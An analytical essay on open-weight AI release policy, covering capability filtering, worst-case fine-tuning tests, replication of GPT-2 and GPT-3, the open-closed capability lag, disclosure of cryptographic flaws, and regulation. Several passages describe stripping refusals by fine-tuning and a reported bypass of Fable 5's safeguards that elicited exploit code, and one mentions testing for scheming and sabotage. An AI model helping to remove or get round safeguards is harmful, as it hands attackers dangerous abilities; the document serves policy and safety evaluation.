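The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the released version kept 47.7 of the 57.2 percentage points that the full version had gained over K3, or about five-sixths. Most of the improvement evidently did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed.

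Removing every skill that helps a hacker would also make a model bad at programming, because exploiting a software flaw takes many of the same skills as repairing one. Both involve reading unfamiliar code, working out where it misbehaves, writing a test and trying again when the test fails. Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be good at this kind of work, and it scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, less than a point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

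OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support the same conclusion. Extra training on hacking exercises barely improved the model's scores, and Wallace and colleagues found that most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. Fixing these faults to make the model a better office assistant would also make it better at hacking.

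Filtering may still be useful here. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so if it filtered only the data for the later training, the model kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. A thorough filter from the beginning might have achieved more.

K3's results also suggest that a lack of examples can limit a model's abilities. K3 did well on general tests, but when British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. NIST reported that the best American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives a possible explanation, which relies on an accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained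 few examples of hacking. If both the accusation and the explanation are right, the safeguards unintentionally filtered hacking examples out of K3's training data.

But the gap did not last. In the British tests in December, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 despite Moonshot's cuts. Leaving out material may delay a hacking ability, but further general training seems able to supply much of that ability.

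Moonshot still deserves credit for accepting a lower score. But the model's weights have been on Hugging Face since early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing material back in. Moonshot's scores do not measure how difficult that would be. By Moonshot's own figures, an attacker could also use DeepSeek's model instead.

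### Testing the model that an attacker could make

Developers who can't be sure of removing an ability can at least estimate, before release, how much an attacker could get from the model. Many have reported only how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates describe the model as released, whereas an attacker would alter it first.

OpenAI's researchers therefore imagined an attacker, either a person or a group, who knows machine learning well, can collect specialised training data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this role using the company's own training software.

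They compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1 with a web browser.

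In cybersecurity, the altered model scored below o3 on every test. None of the models completed an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

The comparison with other open models was not quite fair, because OpenAI did not fine-tune them in the same way. An attacker could have improved those models too, so the tests probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. For a company deciding whether to release a model, overestimating the added risk is safer than underestimating it.

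Thinking Machines used a wider range of tests for Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and their ability to use it. They also tried harmful requests in 17 languages, as text, images and sound, and paired them with harmless requests that looked similar, so a model that refused everything would not have done well. Four outside organisations had early access. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and cyberattacks, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tried to get the models to break Thinking Machines' rules, and Handshake AI examined how the models responded to vulnerable users.

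Many of these tests depend on safeguards that people can remove, so Thinking Machines also tested versions it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. This was a weaker attack than OpenAI's, because the company describes training the models to comply, not giving them extra training in biology or hacking. The results are reassuring about what happens when someone removes the refusals, but they are weaker evidence about what abilities a well-funded team could add.

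### What a test before release has to cover

A 2026 review by Casper and colleagues and a 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues set out what such testing should include. The table combines their main recommendations.

| What people can do with the weights | What the developer should test first |
|---|---|
| Remove the refusals | A version that complies with every request |
| Train the model in a dangerous subject | What it can do after a skilled and well-funded team has fine-tuned it |
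| Give it a web browser, scientific papers or hacking tools | Whether it can use them to make up for missing knowledge |
| Compress the weights, edit them or merge them with another model's | Whether the safeguards survive each change |
| Fine-tune it for an innocent purpose | Whether ordinary training weakens the safeguards |

Tse and colleagues divide possible attackers into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can rework a model thoroughly. The best-resourced attackers have data, money and computing power comparable to the model developer's.

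A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user can download it the same day. A developer who considers each group separately may therefore wrongly conclude that ordinary users are harmless. The developer should assume that the least skilled attackers will eventually have the most dangerous version.

For the same reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to set a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A hosted model can be somewhat more capable because its provider can monitor and block users. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights if the risk would remain acceptable even after someone had maliciously altered it. A yellow model needs restrictions, such as hosted access or release to approved researchers only. A red model should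 not be released in any form until the developer has reassessed it.

The framework sets no score at which a model moves from one zone to the next. Developers are supposed to judge this by the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it and how well society can cope. This is sensible because the same ability is less dangerous when defenders are prepared. But it also gives companies that want to publish their models, including Z.AI, one of the framework's two sponsors, plenty of room to call them green.

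Few developers do this kind of testing. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it before release as an attacker would. Thinking Machines has since done something similar, but RAND's review found that suitable testing of open weights was still rare.

### How hard did the testers try?

A worst-case test finds only the worst result the testers could produce, and someone with more money, better data or more patience may produce a worse one. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of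 mass destruction. Anthropic has full access to that model and can still restrict it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to make a similar judgement and cannot correct it after release.

OpenAI disclosed what its tests had left out. Wallace and colleagues write that their training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model basic tools, although other researchers had got better results by having several AI agents divide up the work. They did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of their professional-level hacking challenges given 367 attempts at each. Making that many attempts on a live network would probably expose an intruder, but nobody would notice them on the intruder's own computer.

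The *Deep Ignorance* figure of 10,000 steps has the same limitation, because it comes from attacks the researchers designed themselves. They acknowledge that other attacks might work better, which is a serious possibility given that unlearning methods did far worse once outsiders attacked them.

The problem gets worse over time, because the weights stay the same while the tools around them improve. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can now connect it to better software or train it on the output of a more capable model, and OpenAI could not have tested for either.

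This matters less if better open-weight models have since come out. An attacker in late 2026 would have little reason to improve gpt-oss when K3.1 Pro is available. The danger is greatest for a model that is far ahead of every other open model when it is released, because attackers then have a reason to keep working on it.

Developers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can show how large it is. Zhang proposes that they describe the assumed attacker before testing, much as medical researchers commit to a plan before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. If a company reports that a team with a million dollars and three months failed to make its model dangerous, readers can judge whether a government with three years would fail too.

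A developer could also allow for what its testers missed by holding back models that come close to the limit as well as those that cross it. Released weights can't be recalled, but testing them again after release could warn defenders about what attackers had become able to do and help the developer decide whether to publish the next model.

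## Does holding a model back buy useful time?

A developer who can't make a model safe to publish can keep the weights private, but this protects people only until someone else releases an equivalent. Staged release and structured access have the same limit. Once attackers can download a similar model, the first developer's filters and identity checks stop only those who don't know about the alternative. Holding a model back can still be worthwhile if it gives defenders enough time to prepare. The amount of time depends on how hard the model is to copy and whether the people able to copy it choose to wait.

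### What copying a model takes

To copy a model without stealing it, someone has to train a new one with similar abilities. They need to know the method, which they usually learn from the developer's paper. They also need comparable training data, enough computing power, and the skill to keep a long training run going.

GPT-2 was fairly easy to reproduce. OpenAI had published a paper and part of the code, and the training text came from public web pages. Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two.

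OpenAI therefore needed many people to cooperate. In 2020 the machine-learning conference ICML accepted over 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations, and universities produced more than half of the papers. Unlike a company, a university department has little power to stop its researchers from publishing a model.

### The copies of GPT-2

| 2019 | Who built it | Weights in the largest version | What they released |
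|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | About 1.5 billion | Smaller versions and training code, then the largest version in September |
| June | Connor Leahy | 1.5 billion | Not the full model, after a change of mind |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, Brown University | 1.5 billion | The full model |
| August | NVIDIA (Megatron) | 8.3 billion | Training code but no weights |
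| September | Salesforce (CTRL) | 1.6 billion | The full model |

The Grover team disagreed with OpenAI about the danger but partly followed its example. Rowan Zellers, the lead researcher, thought the biggest danger was leaving other researchers unable to study such models. He held back the largest version at first because publishing it might "rub people the wrong way". When researchers emailed him, he looked up their names on Google and then gave them the model. The largest Grover was the same size as the full GPT-2 but posed a different risk, because it was better suited to producing fake news. It had learned from news articles together with their headlines and web addresses, so a user could steer it by supplying a headline. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

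Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. The work had taken him about 200 hours, although he had hardly used the necessary software before. He estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him 80% of what he needed, and Google gave him about $43,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI's caution was part of the attraction, since he found it "much cooler to do something scary". He told Shevlane that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same. But the copy he made in those 200 hours turned out to be much worse than GPT-2, mainly, Zellers thought, because he had trained it on too little text.

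Leahy still planned to publish the model after Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, described to him how people might misuse it. Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris didn't think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, but he argued that AI researchers should get used to being cautious about releases before anyone built something far more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once because he didn't want to become famous as the first person to break the norm.

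Other groups also waited without sharing OpenAI's fears. AI21 Labs thought people overrated the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed from GPT-2. According to someone at OpenAI, NVIDIA kept its much larger model back to avoid bad publicity. These groups waited mainly out of courtesy and concern for their reputations, which are also the main reasons people follow publication norms generally.

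OpenAI had less influence over people it had never talked to. On 20 August, it reported that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. It also said it often didn't know whom to approach in other organisations. Two days later, Gokaslan and Cohen, both graduate students, released a full-size replication. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply. On standard measures, their model generally performed slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the next-largest version. They used $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, but most of it went on nine further attempts that did no better than the first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000.

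Google supplied computing to all of these projects except NVIDIA's. According to Gokaslan, its motive was commercial, because such models were then easiest to train on Google's own chips and every published copy advertised the chips. Google asked the students to release theirs quietly. Although Google had helped others break the norm of holding models back, its own researchers followed it a few months later, when they declined to release a chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, partly over safety.

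Salesforce's CTRL was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer. The company's researchers argued that others needed the weights to check their results and build defences, and that scientists could not adequately prevent misuse by regulating themselves. They consulted the Partnership on AI before releasing the model, but not OpenAI's policy team.

Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2, and he calls staged release a partial success. An OpenAI employee admitted to him that the copies made by others contributed to the decision to publish the original in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI's partners studied the model, but no detector of its text came near the accuracy OpenAI considered necessary. If criminals had badly wanted GPT-2, the delay would have postponed their misuse of it but left people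 little better prepared.

### GPT-3, and the leak of LLaMA

Leahy also set out to copy GPT-3, this time intending to publish the result. He wanted researchers without much money to be able to study such models before riskier ones arrived. His group, EleutherAI, released a model with 6 billion weights in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion in February 2022. By then GPT-3 was about two years old and still nine times larger.

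Leahy had been able to copy GPT-2 alone because it generally fitted on a single processor. GPT-3 doesn't, so it has to be split across many machines that work together, which he thought five to ten good engineers could manage. Finding enough processors was harder. Google could not lend enough, and by December 2020 EleutherAI was ready to give up on a full-sized copy. Then CoreWeave, a Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered to buy processors that the group could use in return for testing them. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the deliveries.

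GPT-3's size delayed an open equivalent for much longer than other researchers' restraint had delayed one for GPT-2. BLOOM, an open model of the same size as GPT-3, appeared in July 2022, about two years after OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to customers.

A leak lets others obtain a model without reproducing it. Meta announced LLaMA, in versions of up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023, and a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. People who followed the link got the model without needing Meta's data, processors or engineers. When a developer sends weights to outsiders, as Meta did to approved applicants, the delay can last only until one of them leaks the weights.

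| What a copier needs | GPT-2 in 2019 | GPT-3 in 2020–22 | Change since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A public paper and part of the code | A public paper | The leading companies disclose less, but developers of open models publish detailed papers |
| Data | Text from public web pages | Mostly filtered web text | Copiers can also train on a hosted model's answers |
| Computing | $25,000 to $50,000 | Millions of dollars | Dearer for the best models, cheaper for any given level of ability |
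| Skill | One or two students | Five to ten good engineers | Free software does more of the work |

The computing used for the most advanced models grew about ten-billion-fold between 2010 and early 2022, so students no longer compete with the largest companies. But older models keep getting easier to match. DeepSeek, for example, spent about $6 million on the base model for R1, which was far more capable than GPT-3. A developer that withholds weights to preserve a lead therefore has to keep building better models, because the withheld model becomes easier for others to match.

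### How far behind are open-weight models now?

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers test an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between their release dates. In July 2026 AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

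The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The upper figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the network test less weight because it has only a few such simulations. A model that stalls halfway may also have lost track of a long plan rather than lacked the skill to hack. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

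Other estimates use different evidence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts the gap at four to eight months, based on outside data. Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026) quotes Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, as saying in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the lag ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. The recent figures roughly agree, but the wide range from 2024 suggests that a lag measured on hacking may not apply to biology or other fields.

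Even within hacking, the lag depends on the test. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In December it found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on its simulated networks. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, about five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, so the lag on that test held steady. But Kimi K3 had failed every attempt at the most serious exploits in NIST's test, and attackers may have to wait longer for some abilities than for others.

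The published figures also measure the lag on the day an open model comes out, when it is shortest. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, then five months old. V4-Pro was still the best open model AISI had tested when GLM-5.2 arrived in June, by which time Opus 4.5 was about seven months old. The figures leave out the period when a company uses a new model only internally. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. The companies' true lead is therefore longer than measured, but defenders outside them gain nothing from a model they can't use.

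Most of the people who could end a delay by releasing a similar model are no longer students or colleagues at the same conferences. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American company can't count on a foreign competitor to wait out of courtesy.

### What can defenders do in four to seven months?

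AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for the same reason, but within days *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI was finding flaws far faster than companies could patch them.

Four months is enough time to fix a single flaw, since writing and installing a patch typically takes about eight weeks. But flaws are now reported by the hundred, and by late May open-source projects had patched only a small share of those Anthropic had reported.

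Defenders also get access at different times. Anthropic's launch partners had Mythos Preview from April, almost seven months before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic opened its Mythos models to individual security researchers much later, and someone who first got access in October had only about a month before the Kimi release. Giving more people access at the start would let more defenders use the full delay, but it would also give more people a chance to misuse the model.

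Some defences take longer to put in place than any of these lags. Developing and distributing a vaccine, or replacing a type of encryption across the internet, can take years. A delay of a few months can give defenders time to start such work, but not to finish it.

### Do the ideas matter more than the weights?

A developer who withholds weights but publishes the method may have protected the less important part. The main example is scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve as its developer spends more on it. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published several for language models. The one for computing is roughly

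L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computing, used efficiently, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. Ten times the computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. A company could fit such a curve to small, cheap models and estimate how well a very expensive one would predict text before paying for it.

In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, with about the same amount of training compute. Meta's researchers built on this finding when they designed LLaMA.

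People who fear a race between AI companies object to publishing formulas from which every competitor can learn that a huge investment is likely to pay off and how best to spend it. A better method helps with every later model, while one model's weights become outdated within a year or two. Supporters of publication reply that any large laboratory could work out the formulas from small experiments, and that governments and independent researchers also need them to see what is coming.

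The history of OpenAI's models suggests that each side is right about different people. Leahy could nearly reproduce GPT-2 from published ideas because the computing was cheap. The ideas behind GPT-3 were also public, but for two years his group could not get enough processors to use them at full scale. Published methods therefore help other large companies most, so withholding them matters more for slowing a race between companies. Withholding weights matters more for keeping a dangerous model away from a small criminal group, which could use published weights but could never train the model itself.

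Companies have become more secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead shows this information to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions and what evidence they can.

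### The evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report

In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR data on training runs, computing and the test scores of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

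Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had negotiated the right to share its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether a finding depended significantly on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This partly solves the pretext problem, since someone outside the company saw the hidden material and could have objected if it contradicted the published conclusions. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and scientists normally want more people to examine evidence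 like that.

Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary for getting the assessment at all, but regretted that they covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members of Congress to see the full report.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because its rivals have the processors to use whatever they learn. But a company that only wanted to protect its business would give the same reason and, in this case, make the same redactions. If METR's estimate is right, the stakes are higher than the lag in months suggests, because at twice the speed of progress, a five-month lead contains as much progress as a ten-month lead did before.

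### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of models they had not yet released had led each company to mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that internet users depend on. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They considered the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public.

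Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so other cryptographers could study them without endangering anyone. The December findings concerned systems that people rely on every day. Anthropic was following the logic of coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

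Anyone who reads the announcement learns that there is a weakness to look for. The companies could hardly avoid revealing this, since they were urging everyone to replace the old systems sooner.

The two companies also disclosed that they had made their discoveries separately, which weakens the case for secrecy. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, one company keeping quiet would not have protected anyone for long. If the weaknesses were different, there are probably more for others to find.

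Secrets of this kind tend not to last, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose five organisations have good enough models, and each has a 30% chance of finding a particular weakness within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that none finds it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so there is an 83% chance that at least one does. Real laboratories aren't independent, because they train similar models in similar ways. This makes them more likely to all miss a weakness, but it also means that once two have found it, a third has a more than 30% chance of finding it too.

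The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. By the same reasoning, keeping the results secret won't stop them and can only give defenders a head start. Defenders now have a known remedy to apply in that time, which OpenAI did not have for fake news in 2019. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones earlier, instead of several years from now. Organisations that move more slowly will depend on the secret for longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, the move won't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

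The secret may last longer than the four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking, because the models that found the weaknesses were ahead of anything on sale. Outsiders could judge this better if they knew the discovery dates, which would show how closely one leading laboratory followed the other. Without them, a bank or hospital planning its own move has to guess how long it has.

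## Are voluntary norms enough, or should law decide?

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves what to disclose about weaknesses in today's cryptography, after consulting the US government. The banks and hospitals that rely on that cryptography had no say. Decisions about releasing a model usually involve even fewer people, because the developer tests its own model, judges the results and decides whether to publish. Some people think the field's norms can keep these decisions responsible, while others want a public authority with the power to refuse a release.

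### Why leave it to norms?

Developers know their own models best because they have the weights, test results nobody else has seen, and staff who can tell a dangerous new ability from a familiar one. Governments have hired some experts, at the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, but these testers often see a model only shortly before its release.

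Norms can also change faster than statutes. The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later. Legislators added rules for such models, adopted the Act in 2024, gave developers until August 2025 to comply, and set fines to begin in August 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model.

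Scientists have another reason to prefer norms, because norms leave dissenters free to act. Ron Fouchier had to wait for a Dutch minister before publishing his bird flu paper, even after the American advisory board had dropped its objections. By contrast, nobody could stop two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, from publishing their copy of GPT-2 in 2019 while OpenAI was still withholding the original. If the law had enforced OpenAI's caution, they would have committed an offence by releasing a model that, as far as anyone knows, did little harm.

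The argument about freedom is strongest for papers and small models. A law that covered only the most capable models would affect almost no university laboratories, because hardly any can afford to train one.

### Why call in a public authority?

We don't let drug companies approve their own drugs, however good their chemists are. An AI developer stands to gain money and prestige from releasing a model, yet it also decides what counts as safe enough. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its safeguards had become good enough to release Fable 5 to the public. It may well have been right, but it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

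Norms also fail if a single developer ignores them. Suppose ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each is 90% likely to hold it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one will probably release its model.

Unwise releases can happen even when no developer is reckless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. If every developer makes an honest but imperfect estimate of the harm a model would do, the one with the lowest estimate will release it, so the group will release models more often than its average member thinks wise. They suggested that a developer who sees others holding back should take this as evidence that their own estimate is too low. A law would stop the most optimistic developer without relying on them to doubt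 their own judgment, but only in countries that enforce it.

The people at risk often have no connection with the developer. A customer who dislikes a company's release policy can switch to a competitor, but a pensioner who receives a fraudulent letter written by a model was never a customer. The pensioner can at least vote for or against legislators.

I find the case for public authority stronger for the few models that could cause deaths or widespread damage, and the case for voluntary norms stronger for all others. But a public authority solves these problems only if it has expertise, follows published rules, and gives reasons for its decisions.

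### The review board that never formed

In May 2022, Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and two colleagues at Stanford proposed a compromise in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, which called for the field to set up a review board. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share, and researchers would apply, explaining what access they needed and how they would handle the risks. The board would assess each application and make a recommendation, but the developer would make the final decision. Liang and his colleagues hoped that shared norms would emerge from these cases.

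A difficult case for the proposal came up within weeks. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, fine-tuned EleutherAI's open model with 6 billion weights on posts from 4chan's notoriously offensive politics forum, and let it post there through automated accounts. He also put the model on Hugging Face. Liang and Rob Reich, who co-wrote the essay, organised a public condemnation that hundreds of people signed, and Hugging Face disabled the downloads. Kilcher had never asked for anyone's approval, and a board of the kind the essay proposed could not have made him do so.

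Developers never gave such a board a regular role in their releases. In June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint advice on deploying language models, which left each company in charge of its own decisions. Liang and Bommasani later worked on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies without needing their permission.

The proposal gave companies little reason to take part. A company that submitted its plans to the board would have exposed them to criticism and perhaps delay, while a company that stayed away would have lost nothing. AISI and CAISI later took on part of the board's intended role by testing models before release, under agreements with the companies. Like the proposed board, they advise developers, who decide whether to release their models.

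### Norms that became legal duties

Legislators have mostly turned the documentation norm into law. The table covers the three main laws on advanced models, as they stand in December 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Any general-purpose model, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties for developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue | Models above 10²⁶ operations from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
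| Main duties | Document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Above the threshold, also test it, reduce serious risks and protect it from theft | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Much the same as in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
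| Start date | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The thresholds count the arithmetic operations that a developer uses in training. A common estimate is six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of words, or parts of words, in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion of these, which gives

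6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model is therefore above the European threshold and below the American ones.

DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each word. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion words or parts of words, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below all three thresholds, although R1 was close to the best models of its time. The European Commission can add a model to the stricter category if it judges the model capable enough. Without such a power, a law based on the amount of computing used in training will fail to cover the most efficient developers.

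The European Act exempts developers of open models from preparing most of the documentation if they publish the weights, describe the model's structure and let anyone use, change and share the model. They still have to respect copyright and summarise their training data. Models with a restrictive licence like Llama's don't qualify, and neither do models in the stricter category. California's law has no exemption for open weights.

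To help developers comply, the Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, written by independent experts. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. For models in the stricter category, signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they release the model. The report resembles a system card, except that it has a deadline and the AI Office can ask questions about it. Signatories also promise to report within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and to protect the model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them.

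None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban as part of the RAISE Act in 2025, but amendments removed it in 2026. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. Such an order would work for a hosted model but not for weights people have already downloaded.

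The American laws may not last in their present form. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state laws on AI.

### The US government steps in

The federal government first chose a voluntary approach. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a framework for reviewing models. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". This period comes before even a limited release, although news reports often described it as 30 days before public release. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and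 some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also specified that none of this authorized compulsory licensing.

Ten days later, the government imposed a binding restriction anyway. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

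The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. If such a method had worked broadly, anyone could have used it to get most of what Anthropic was reserving for vetted users of Mythos. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a rule meant to keep technology away from foreign military intelligence services.

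Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed nothing special. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. It warned that recalling models over flaws of this size would halt releases across the industry.

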